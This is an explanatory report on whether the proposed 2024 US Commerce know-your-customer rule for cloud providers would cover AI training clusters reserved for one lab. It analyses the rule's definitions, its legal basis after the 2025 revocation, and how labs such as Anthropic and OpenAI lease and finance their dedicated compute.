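# Whether the 2024 proposed US cloud customer identification rule covers AI clusters dedicated to one customer

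## What the proposal would require and where it stands

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and to tell the government when a foreign person uses their machines to train a large AI model. Banks have followed identification requirements of this kind, known as "know your customer" rules, for decades. Commerce has not finalized the proposed rule, so cloud companies do not have to comply with it yet.

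AI labs often get their computing from a company that fills a hall or a whole site with linked machines and reserves all of them for one lab, rather than by opening an account online and renting a few servers. Whether the proposal would cover that arrangement depends on a handful of definitions, many of which Commerce copied from an executive order of January 2021. It also depends on how much of the proposal can still go ahead, because President Trump revoked the second executive order behind it in January 2025.

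### Renting servers, whole machines or a building

With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a customer rents processing power, storage or network capacity and runs any software it likes on it. According to the Department of Commerce's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the attraction is that the customer avoids the direct cost of maintaining and operating the servers. An online word processor is software as a service rather than IaaS, because its users work with the provider's program and cannot swap in their own. Platform as a service lies between the two, with the customer writing an application and the provider supplying the operating system and tools underneath it.

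Most rented servers are virtual. Software splits one physical machine into several simulated computers, which the provider rents to different customers. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole physical machines and controls the operating system and all the software that runs on it, while the operator supplies and maintains the hardware.

A single-tenant cluster is a group of linked machines reserved for one customer. It can be bare metal or virtual, and a customer can also rent a single bare-metal server in a hall full of servers used by others. In colocation, by contrast, the landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and the tenant brings its own computers. Commerce expressly includes "dedicated" and bare-metal servers among the products it wants to cover, but it describes them as individual physical machines, not as clusters.

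### Why Commerce wanted the names

An attacker working from rented servers is hard to catch. The Department of Commerce described foreign actors who used American infrastructure to steal data, spy and threaten critical infrastructure, then moved quickly to replacement servers. By the time investigators arrive with a legal demand, the account is empty and the evidence may be gone. Resellers add to the problem because a foreign company can rent American servers and re-rent them without recording who its customers are. The American provider can then give investigators only the reseller's name.

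By 2024 Commerce also worried that a malicious actor might rent large-scale computing to train an AI model that helps with attacks or automates them.

Of these two worries, the one about training applies to a single-tenant cluster more than to almost anything else in the cloud business. The other applies much less. An operator that sets aside a whole hall for one lab already knows who the lab is, though perhaps not who is behind it, and a lab with that much equipment committed to it can hardly disappear overnight and reappear elsewhere, so identity checks would add fairly little. The proposal's purpose therefore doesn't settle whether it covers dedicated clusters, and the answer has to come from the definitions.

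Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the first worry is. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little about the exact nature of the threat nearly a decade into a declared emergency.

### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

President Obama declared the emergency on 1 April 2015 in Executive Order 13694, in response to cyberattacks from abroad. The declaration let the President use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows a president to restrict dealings with foreign persons while an emergency lasts. Both of the later orders on cloud customers depend on that declaration.

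President Trump signed the first of these, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021. Lawyers immediately read it as a know-your-customer measure, and Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021), in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)*, told readers to expect identification and recordkeeping obligations for American providers with foreign business. Section 1 of the order directs Commerce to propose those obligations. Section 2 provides for "special measures", which limit particular foreigners' access to American infrastructure, and section 5 defines the terms.

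Commerce started with an advance notice, a document in which an agency asks questions before it drafts anything. It published the notice on 24 September 2021 and received 21 comments. Going by the Department of Commerce's summary, the commenters disagreed about a good deal:

- Many wanted a broad reading of who counts as a provider, to catch as much malicious activity as possible. Others wanted a narrow one that would leave out companies selling only platforms or software.
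- Many supported recordkeeping duties. Some thought the whole exercise would fail, since capable attackers know how to get around identity checks.
- Providers reported that they collected no uniform set of customer data, though they normally asked for an email address and a payment method.
- Some warned that the threat of special measures would push foreign customers to foreign clouds.

The commenters who addressed foreign subsidiaries of American providers agreed that these subsidiaries are not themselves US providers, and Commerce accepted that view. The summary of comments does not mention clusters reserved for a single customer. The definitions come from a 2021 discussion about rented servers in general.

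The AI provisions come from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's general order on artificial intelligence of 30 October 2023. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) presented it to Congress as a further step under the same emergency and statute. Section 4.2(c) directs Commerce to require reports when a foreign person uses an American provider to train a large AI model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Section 4.2(d) extends customer identification to foreign resellers of American infrastructure.

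The proposal of 29 January 2024 combined the two orders. It would add eleven sections (7.300 to 7.310) to part 7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, where Commerce keeps its rules on information technology supply chains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency best known for export controls, is in charge of it. BIS's announcement of the draft, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), described the requirements as consistent with how industry and the public understand infrastructure products.

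Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and some industry groups objected to the proposal. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, said the product definition was so vague that it could cover virtually any online service where users enter information. That objection concerns the outer limits of the definition, so it does little to help an operator of rented bare-metal machines, which the draft mentions by name. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby with no connection to the Department, urged the government to revise or rescind the underlying 2021 order. It argued that customer checks are costly, burden small firms most and do little to reduce abuse at scale.

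### The four duties

The proposal has four main parts.

1. Every US provider would run a customer identification program, a written set of procedures for finding out who its customers are. It would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and would verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreign individual who substantially controls a customer or owns at least 25 percent of it.
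2. A US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that maintain an identification program of the same standard. On evidence that a reseller had failed to do so, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.
3. The Secretary of Commerce could impose special measures, prohibiting or restricting accounts for a named foreign person, or for foreign persons in a named jurisdiction, after an investigation and consultation with other departments.
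4. A US provider would report to Commerce when it knows of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model of the kind described in the 2023 order.

The proposal would let each provider choose how to verify its customers' identities, based on its own assessment of risk, as long as the methods let it form a reasonable belief about who each customer is. The provider would have to keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and certify to the Department of Commerce each year that it had reviewed and updated its program. The department expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule.

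A provider could ask the Secretary to exempt it from the identification requirements on the ground that it follows good security practice against abuse. The request could cover the whole company or a specific type of account or lessee. An operator whose only customers are a few large labs seems a natural applicant, but the requirements would still apply to it unless the Secretary granted an exemption. Commerce tied the exemption procedure to the identification sections, so an exempt provider would still be subject to the training reporting requirements.

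Violations would carry civil or criminal penalties under IEEPA. Commerce's examples of violations include failing to create an identification program, failing to file the yearly certification, and failing to disclose a reportable AI transaction that the provider knew or should have known about.

### Dormant, as of December 2026

The proposal's federal rulemaking identification number is 0694-AJ35. No final rule under that number has been found, nor has a notice withdrawing the proposal. The other official evidence is indirect, and most of it suggests that nobody is actively working on the proposal.

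The Unified Agenda is the government's published list of regulations its agencies are preparing. In the 2026 edition, the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* names three upcoming BIS actions as the most important: a new framework for AI-related export controls, a tariff procedure for copper products, and looser export controls on drones. The cloud rule's absence from these three shows only that it is not a top priority. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a digest of Commerce's agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, is broader and so more informative. It sorts the Department's trade-related rules into short-term, long-term, completed and withdrawn, and the cloud proposal is in none of the four groups. The firm looked only at rules that affect international trade, so it might have left this one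 out. But the digest lists several other BIS rules on information and communications technology, including a long-term item on certain data center transactions.

The proposal's absence from the agenda does not mean that BIS has withdrawn it. The Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026) explains that agencies may issue rules they never listed, and that each edition reports only the withdrawals since the previous edition. The proposal's absence from the list of rules awaiting White House clearance is even weaker evidence. *Executive Order Review Search Results* showed 173 entries around 21 October 2026, including two from BIS, neither of which was this proposal. But the list also omitted the export rule on remote access to chips that BIS issued in November, the Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote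 Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, is still in force. A declared emergency lapses unless the President renews it each year, and President Trump renewed the one underlying this order on 24 March 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) lists the order among the steps for which the emergency must continue. It marks only Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

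### What the 2025 revocation took away

President Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. This removed one of the two orders that Commerce had relied on, but it did not withdraw the proposal, which remains on the Department's docket until Commerce acts on it. The proposal's preamble names the order that each duty would carry out. The section numbers below follow the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

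| Duty | Main proposed section | Order Commerce said it was implementing | Status of that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification programs | 7.302 | 13984, section 1 | In force |
| Control of foreign resellers | 7.303 | 14110, section 4.2(d) | Revoked |
| Special measures | 7.307 | 13984, section 2 | In force |
| Reports of AI training | 7.308 | 14110, section 4.2(c) | Revoked |

The proposal's authority citation, the line in which an agency names a regulation's legal basis, seems a weak argument for keeping all four. It lists Executive Order 13984 and not 14110, so the legal basis it names is still in place. But a citation cannot give an agency power that the cited order does not contain, and in its own explanation Commerce bases the training reports on Order 14110 alone.

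The reseller duty has a firmer legal basis than the table suggests. The 2021 order already requires Commerce to set out how providers should verify any foreign person "acting as a lessee or sub-lessee", and a reseller's customer is effectively a sub-lessee. Commerce could plausibly rebuild at least part of the duty on that wording, which would support identity checks more readily than the requirement to cut off a reseller within 30 days.

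The training reports have no comparable legal basis. As Commerce describes it, the 2021 order covers customer identification, provider recordkeeping and when the government may block someone's access. It has no provision on what the customer computes. To finalize the reporting requirement, Commerce would need another authority, most obviously a new executive order, which the President could still issue under the 2015 emergency. Until then, the reporting requirement has the weakest legal basis of the proposed duties, though it best fits a single-lab cluster.

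## How clusters for a single lab are owned, run and paid for

A lab can have a cluster to itself without owning any of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, took both numbers from the company's filing to go public. The buildings and chips covered by those leases belong to other companies, and one site can involve four or five of them.

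### What a cluster is made of

Whether the proposal covers a company depends on what that company provides, so it helps to take a cluster apart.

- Land and building. A developer usually finds the site, gets the permits and puts up the building. It often works through a company created for that one project, which borrows the money and owns the result.
- Power and cooling. These normally come with the building, though a separate firm may build the power plant or the substation. The lab may carry the cost even so. Some of Anthropic's power and site contracts run for 20 years, and some make it pay whatever the fuel costs, with no cap.
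- Machines. These are the AI chips (Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or others) and the servers, racks and network equipment around them. The lab, a cloud company or a leasing company may own them.
- Day-to-day operation. Somebody has to replace failed boards, repair the network and keep the cooling running. One company may look after the building and another the machines inside it.
- Software. The operating system is at the bottom. Above it is the job scheduler, the program that decides which machines work on which task, and then the training code. A lab like OpenAI or Anthropic supplies its own training code, but either side may run the layers below it.

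Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has added its own software layer, which distributes its work across different chips at different cloud companies.

The machines cost far more than the building. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by a research organization that tracks AI hardware, puts the debt for a little over 1 gigawatt of TPU systems for Anthropic at $34.5 billion. Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of data center space to house Anthropic's machines. The debt per gigawatt is therefore roughly three times as high for the machines as for the buildings. Machines also go out of date sooner than buildings, so their leases run for about five years, compared with ten or twenty for buildings.

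The length of a contract is therefore a useful clue to what it is for. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* lists a $9.1 billion, 20-year "compute deal" between Anthropic and Riot Platforms. A deal that long is probably mostly about buildings and power, even though it is called a compute deal.

### Five kinds of contract

The table shows the usual division of work under each type of contract, starting with the type under which the lab does the most itself, but real deals mix the types.

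| Contract | Building, power and cooling | Machines | Upkeep of the machines | System software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site lease | Landlord | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Equipment lease | Lab arranges separately | Leasing company | Lab, or a contractor it hires | Lab |
| Bare-metal rental | Operator | Operator | Operator | Lab |
| Managed cluster | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator, at least in part |
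| Training to order | Company doing the training | Company doing the training | Company doing the training | Company doing the training |

Colocation is a site lease on a small scale, and a lab can rent a whole building or campus on the same terms. A very large example is the PORTS-Pike campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it had secured about 8 gigawatts, counting only the power available to computing equipment. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that the lease runs for 20 years and that the first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will own the campus. OpenAI will pay only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure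 deal*.

The reports name two different operators for PORTS-Pike. Deutscher wrote that SB Energy will operate the campus, while Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA backs Ohio AI campus for OpenAI at PORTS-Pike*, reported that OpenAI plans to build and operate an AI facility there with Nvidia chips and networking. Both are probably right, with SB Energy running the power and cooling and OpenAI running the computers. Ownership of the chips is less clear. OpenAI could buy them, or it could lease them from someone else, which would add an equipment lease to the site lease. OpenAI did not disclose the cost of the campus.

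Anthropic made a similar arrangement the same month. Macquarie (2026), an Australian asset manager, announced a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, that will develop and operate purpose-built sites and lease them to Anthropic, focusing first on the United States. Funds that Macquarie manages will own the company together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Macquarie did not disclose the capacity or price, and said only that the term would be long.

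In an equipment lease, the lab rents the machines from a company that has no part in running them. Anthropic's TPU deal, the one behind the $34.5 billion of debt, works this way:

1. Anthropic commits to lease the racks for five years.
2. A company set up for this one transaction, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors on the strength of that commitment.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic. They arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.
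4. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt. If the payments stop, the racks serve as collateral.

Epoch AI describes AI XPV Platform's role as purely financial. Anthropic goes elsewhere for a building to house the racks and people to look after them.

In a bare-metal rental, the operator handles only the hardware, and the lab's engineers install the operating system remotely. In a managed cluster, the operator also runs some of the system software, such as the job scheduler or the storage system, while the lab chooses the code, the data and the model. An operator that runs the scheduler can normally see which jobs are running, on how many machines and for how long. A bare-metal operator mostly sees power use, network traffic and broken parts.

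Outsiders can rarely tell a bare-metal rental from a managed cluster. Anthropic's 2026 contracts with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, are an example. Forlini values them at up to $120.5 billion through 2029, for the use of Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from the revised version of Anthropic's filing that either side can leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Since SpaceX owns the chips, this is more than a site lease, but that doesn't show who administers the operating system. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes the original contract as "access" to SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II clusters, which need not mean that Anthropic has either cluster to itself.

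Amazon's Project Rainier in Indiana is more clearly a dedicated site. In late 2025 it had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in seven buildings, with 30 buildings and 2.2 gigawatts planned, according to *Anthropic's $50B Infrastructure Pivot*, an article on the blog of Introl, an infrastructure vendor. Amazon opened the $11 billion campus, and Anthropic uses Amazon's chips and cloud service there. Amazon therefore seems to fill every role up to the operating system, and perhaps some above it.

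The price of the Indiana capacity alone is hard to establish because neither of the two figures below separates Indiana from Amazon's other sites. InterCapital reports that Anthropic promised in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, in return for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives a minimum of $110.0 billion, which Anthropic owes Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity.

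Under training to order, the customer gives another company data and a description of the model it wants. That company trains the model on machines it owns or rents and delivers the result, so the customer never uses a cluster directly. None of the large contracts described here works like this, because OpenAI and Anthropic train their own models. Training to order is harder to distinguish from a managed cluster if the customer writes the training code but the operator's staff start and supervise the run.

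### From builder to cloud company to lab

Several of the largest sites operate under a chain of two or more contracts. A builder leases a data center to a cloud company, which fills it with machines and rents all of it to one lab. The cloud company is then the builder's tenant and the lab's supplier.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the flagship of its Stargate building program, follows this pattern closely. Crusoe, a data center developer, and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the site and raised $15 billion in debt and equity for it, according to a *Financial Times* report that the technology writer Siegler quotes. Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years, buy about 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and lease the computing power to OpenAI. Another company may also be involved, since Parsers VC's *Texas AI Factory "Stargate" Secures Massive Funding Boost* says that Lancium is responsible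 for the land and the power infrastructure.

The campus has eight buildings with about 103 megawatts of computing equipment each, or 824 megawatts in all. Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors on 10 September 2026 that six had been "delivered to the customer". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes this meant that the chips were installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips and does not operate the facility. It estimates that the last two buildings were running by early November and puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion.

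Oracle (2025) described Abilene in a fact sheet as "up and running on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure", the name of its general cloud service. That suggests OpenAI gets something close to Oracle's ordinary product on a huge scale, but Oracle did not say how much of the system software it runs there and how much it leaves to OpenAI. It also did not give a price for the Abilene capacity.

As far as anyone has reported, OpenAI has these buildings to itself, but not the whole complex. It dropped a plan to expand at Abilene in March 2026, and Microsoft took over the project next door, which includes two more buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, reported that Crusoe is building for both companies.

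The roles also differ between Stargate sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) concluded from 2025 announcements that Oracle would own the hardware at five of the seven US locations and SoftBank at the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. SB Energy, which belongs to the same group as SoftBank, is building and operating the Milam County site.

In November 2025, Anthropic and the cloud company Fluidstack announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers in the United States. Five project companies are building the sites and will lease them to Fluidstack, which will lease the space to Anthropic. The figures below are from Epoch AI, and the capacity again counts only computing equipment.

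| Site | Developer | Capacity | Project debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.7 billion |

At Lake Mariner, in upstate New York, Fluidstack starts paying TeraWulf rent as each building is finished. The lease runs for ten years, with two five-year extension options. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for "related deployment and operating services". Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* lists a different company, AI XPV Platform, as the owner of the chips, and lists the user only as "Anthropic (likely)". It projects that all 378 megawatts will be running by the end of March 2027, up from 42 in August 2026.

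At Abilene, Oracle leases a building, buys chips and rents them out together. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack leases a building and provides labor, but Anthropic gets the machines through a separate lease. Anthropic's arrangement therefore combines an equipment lease with a serviced building, and it doesn't match any single row of the table of contract types.

Anthropic expects to make more use of an approach that its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, calls Anthropic Direct. Global Data Center Hub summarizes it as leasing chips directly and placing them in dedicated facilities that others operate for Anthropic. The first such facility opened in 2026, and the filing names Fluidstack USA I Inc. as a provider of development and operations services.

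According to Forlini, however, the partners that secure and manage the Anthropic Direct sites also lease Anthropic the computing, for $125.2 billion over five years. If that is right, some of these deals are closer to bare-metal rentals. The documented financing at Lake Mariner fits Global Data Center Hub's version better, but Anthropic may well use both arrangements. Epoch AI's account omits what Anthropic pays Fluidstack and doesn't specify which operating tasks Fluidstack performs.

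### Who pays if the lab cannot

Lenders hesitate to rely on young companies for a decade of rent, so chip suppliers often back the payments. If Fluidstack misses rent at Lake Mariner, Google can pay it and take over the lease. If Anthropic stops paying for its TPU racks, Broadcom, which supplies them, can take over the lease on them or arrange a sale. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses in Ohio if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant is found. These companies don't run or use the clusters today, but after a default one of them could hold the lease on a building or on the machines in it.

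A signed contract doesn't guarantee that a cluster will exist. In its revised filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic reported commitments of all kinds totaling about $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that is under contracts that can still be terminated or that depend on unmet conditions, such as a supplier securing financing or a building. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a cloud company, lapses if Lambda fails to secure its facility lease. The totals in press reports partly overlap, so adding them together would count some capacity twice.

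Sometimes the companies don't name each other in their filings. Anthropic reported buying $5.0 billion of short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 without naming the seller. SpaceX reported $5.028 billion of revenue in the same quarter from a "Customer B", more than a third of its total revenue. Cape Fear Advisors notes that neither filing connects the two figures, though Bloomberg reported in October that Customer B is Anthropic.

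## Is a cluster rented whole to one lab an IaaS product?

A cluster rented whole to one lab is almost certainly an IaaS product if the lab rents bare-metal machines. Section 7.301 of the proposal defines the term, and a bare-metal rental meets every condition in the definition, which gives bare-metal servers as an example. A managed cluster very likely qualifies too, though the case gets weaker as the operator takes over more of the system software. Operators have some decent arguments against both conclusions, most of which depend on a single word.

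Qualifying as an IaaS product is only the first condition for coverage and does not by itself require the operator to check or report anything.

### The definition and where it came from

Under the Department of Commerce's wording, an IaaS product has to meet four conditions.

1. It is a product or service.
2. Somebody offers it "to a consumer". Free and trial offers count.
3. It provides processing, storage, networks "or other fundamental computing resources".
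4. The consumer can use it to run software that is "not predefined", including operating systems and applications.

Under the definition, the consumer of an IaaS product typically does not control most of the hardware, but does control the operating systems, storage and applications. The definition covers managed products, where the provider looks after some of the system configuration or maintenance, and unmanaged ones, where the provider only has to keep the product available. It also covers virtualized products and "dedicated" products, where one person gets all the computing resources of a physical machine. Commerce gives "bare-metal servers" as an example of a dedicated product.

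Commerce copied nearly all of this definition from section 5 of Executive Order 13984, which dates from January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released. Whoever drafted it was probably not thinking about whole campuses for one AI lab. Commerce could narrow the definition in a final rule, but because the order is still in force, Commerce would probably have to explain why it was departing from the President's wording.

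### Two example contracts

Labs and operators rarely publish the relevant details, so the definition is easier to test on two invented contracts. In both, an American operator owns 4,000 servers, each with eight AI chips, in a hall in Texas. After several months of negotiation, it reserves all of them for one lab for six years. The operator's technicians replace failed parts and keep the network running. The contracts differ only in who handles the software.

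| | Bare-metal rental | Managed cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Lab installs its own | Operator installs and updates it |
| Job scheduler and storage system | Lab | Operator |
| Training code, data and model | Lab | Lab |
| What the lab can install | Anything | Any program, but no other operating system |

The managed contract is a deliberately hard case. A large lab might well insist on full administrator rights, which would make the two contracts much more similar.

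### A product or service, offered to a consumer

Both contracts are for a product or service, since the operator supplies working machines and their upkeep for a fee. Calling the contract a lease doesn't change this. Executive Order 13984 describes IaaS as a way to use servers "offered for rent or lease", and it requires Commerce to set procedures for identifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". The next section covers the harder question of equipment leased without any upkeep.

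The operator's better argument is that the cluster was never "offered." A cloud company offers a server by listing it on a website at a price, and anyone with a credit card can accept. In the two examples, the operator and the lab spent months negotiating terms for a particular hall, and nobody else could have bought the result. The mention of free and trial offers also suggests that the drafters had services listed in a catalog in mind.

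Still, the condition is that someone offers the product to "a consumer", in the singular. The offer doesn't have to be public, and in ordinary contract law a company can make an offer to one person. The proposal's definition of an Account also requires a formal business relationship with recorded transactions, which fits a six-year contract at least as well as an online sign-up. If negotiation took a product outside the rule, any cloud company could avoid the rule for its biggest customers by negotiating their terms individually.

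Even an industry trade group appears to have assumed that the rule would cover business contracts. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024) asked Commerce to drop customer identification for mass-market products aimed at individuals and smaller businesses, and to require lighter checks for everything else. The request for lighter checks makes sense only if products for large business customers are IaaS products.

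The "offered" argument is strongest for an operator that exists to serve one lab and has never marketed its machines to anyone else. Even then, the operator would have to persuade a court to read "offered" as "offered generally". An operator that pitches clusters to several labs could hardly make the argument.

"Consumer" is a stranger choice of word. Commerce does not define it, but defines "customer" as any individual or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account. Courts often presume that drafters who use two different words mean two different things, and many American consumer protection laws apply only to individuals who buy for personal or household use, which excludes AI labs.

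But the rest of the proposal would make no sense if only households could be consumers. A dedicated product goes to "a single person", and the proposal defines a person as an individual or an entity. Providers would also have to collect corporate customers' business names, principal places of business and beneficial owners' names.

The word more likely comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce agency that published a widely used definition of cloud computing. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) uses "consumer" throughout for whoever uses a cloud service. NIST's guide to applying that definition, *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018), treats "consumer" and "cloud service customer" as synonyms. A lab is a consumer in this sense under both example contracts.

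### Computing resources, and software of the lab's own choice

The cluster easily meets the condition about computing resources. The chips do the processing, the links between servers form a network, and the hall has storage. Any one of these would be enough, because the list ends in "or". The Department of Commerce expressly excluded only domain name registration from the definition, because a registrar supplies no computing resources. A landlord who supplies only a building could try to make the same argument, but the operator in these examples could not.

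The bare-metal contract also meets the software condition, because the lab installs all the software itself, including the operating system.

The managed contract is less clear. The lab writes its own training code, which the operator could not have defined in advance. But the lab cannot replace the operating system, and the definition refers to software "including operating systems and applications". That phrase has two possible meanings:

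- The consumer must be able to run operating systems and applications of its choice. On this reading the managed contract fails.
- Operating systems and applications are examples of the software that counts. On this reading the lab's own programs are enough.

The list is more naturally read as a set of examples, because the definition goes on to include managed products. This reading also fits NIST's approach. In Simmon's guide, an infrastructure service can come with an operating system already installed. The guide explains "arbitrary software", NIST's counterpart to software that is not predefined, as the ability to run many types of software.

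The proposal, however, describes a managed product as one where the provider is responsible for "some aspects" of configuration or maintenance. If the operator ran everything except the lab's code, and accepted only code written with the operator's own tools, the service would look more like platform as a service instead. Mell and Grance distinguish platform from infrastructure services in roughly this way, since a platform customer controls its applications but not the operating system, while an infrastructure customer controls both.

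Commerce did not expressly exclude platforms, even though some commenters on its 2021 notice asked it to exclude companies that sell only platforms or finished software. A platform-like cluster might therefore still be an IaaS product, but the operator would have a reasonable argument that it is not. The managed contract in the example does not provide a platform-like cluster. The lab can install any program it likes, including compilers, libraries and tools the operator has never seen, so a court would probably find that the software is not predefined.

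### The complaint about "predefined"

The proposal does not define "predefined", and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition made this gap central to its opposition. The coalition argued that "software" can mean almost any code, so if it is enough for users to supply some code of their own, then blogging platforms, email and cloud storage are all IaaS products. The Motion Picture Association had already argued for a reading that covers domain registration, online advertising and payment processors.

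Commerce's estimates of how many companies the rule would affect do not clarify the rule's scope. According to the coalition, the low estimate was 25 providers, while the analysis of small businesses started from about 1,800 telecommunications resellers. The coalition thought a different census category, with more than 17,000 businesses, fit the definition better. The figure of 25 would be weak support for an operator's argument that Commerce had only the big public clouds in mind, since it is a low estimate and Commerce admitted that it lacked data on how many of the resellers sell IaaS products.

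The coalition's most convincing criticism concerns the preamble, the explanation that Commerce published ahead of the proposed regulatory text. Commerce wrote there that the definition would capture three kinds of internet service:

- content delivery networks, which keep copies of web content close to its readers
- proxy services, which relay a user's traffic
- domain name resolution, which turns a web address into the numerical address of a server

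Customers can adjust the settings of these services, but they generally cannot install an operating system or run their own programs. The coalition concluded that the examples contradict the regulatory text. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted the same mismatch in a client summary, pointing out that customers use proxies and name resolution for predefined tasks.

CCIA, a second trade group, argued in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* that services like those in the examples mainly carry content, so Commerce would be indirectly regulating the flow of information across borders. Congress excluded such information from the President's emergency powers under IEEPA.

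The coalition seems right that the examples don't fit the text. But a lab's cluster is nowhere near this boundary, and the coalition's own suggested wording shows why. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition asked Commerce to make two changes if it insisted on going ahead:

- "Software" should mean applications that can execute code capable of harming other systems and networks.
- Software should count as "not predefined" only if the customer has complete control over its contents and capabilities. Choosing from a menu of templates or scripts would not be enough.

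Both example contracts would probably still count as IaaS products under the amendment the operators' trade group requested. The lab fully controls the training code it writes, and a general-purpose server that can run that code can also run an attack tool. An operator that wants its clusters excluded would need a different amendment.

The coalition also argued that a definition this vague is arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, and that a court should therefore set it aside. If a court agreed, the definition would not apply to any product, even clusters that clearly fit its wording.

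### How much the preamble counts

A preamble carries less weight than the text of a regulation. Vincent (2013), in *The role of a preamble in an IBR*, an email from the Federal Register's legal staff, explained that a final rule must have a preamble, but that the preamble is not "prescriptive" and contains no regulatory text. If a proxy service does not fit the definition of an IaaS product, then Commerce could not make it one just by listing it in the preamble.

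Where the text is unclear, however, a preamble can matter a great deal. In *Where to Find Authoritative Guidance on Regulatory Meaning*, the law professor Kevin Stack argued that the preamble to a final rule is the most authoritative guidance an agency issues on what the rule means. He reasoned that the agency publishes the preamble in its own name, other parts of the government usually review it, and the rule's survival in court depends partly on the preamble's quality. He contrasted preambles with guidance documents that lower-level officials can issue on their own.

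But Stack was writing about final rules, and this preamble belongs to a proposal. Agencies must write preambles for both, under the federal publishing rule in eCFR's *Preamble requirements*. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's *What is a preamble* explains that an agency uses a proposal's preamble to give its reasons and the alternatives it is considering, and to ask the public for information. It uses a final rule's preamble to address the comments it received. Commerce specifically asked for comments on which categories of product fall within the definition. Its examples are therefore provisional, and a final rule would come with a new preamble that could drop them.

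Little of this matters for dedicated clusters, because the proposed regulation itself includes bare-metal servers and managed products. Their coverage does not depend on the preamble.

### Who controls the hardware

In both example contracts, the operator's technicians do all the repairs and the lab works remotely. The lab therefore fits the definition's description of a consumer who does not control most of the hardware.

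A contract may let the lab choose the network layout, set the firmware or keep its own engineers on site. The lab can control some of the hardware in these ways and still be renting an IaaS product, because the 2021 order says only that the consumer "typically" does not manage or control "most" of the underlying hardware. The order loosened the comparable sentence in "The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing" (Mell and Grance), which states without either qualifier that the consumer does not manage or control the underlying cloud infrastructure.

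"Typically" also makes the sentence hard to read as a condition, because it describes the usual case and allows for others. This matters mainly when the lab runs most or all of the hardware itself, as it does under an equipment lease.

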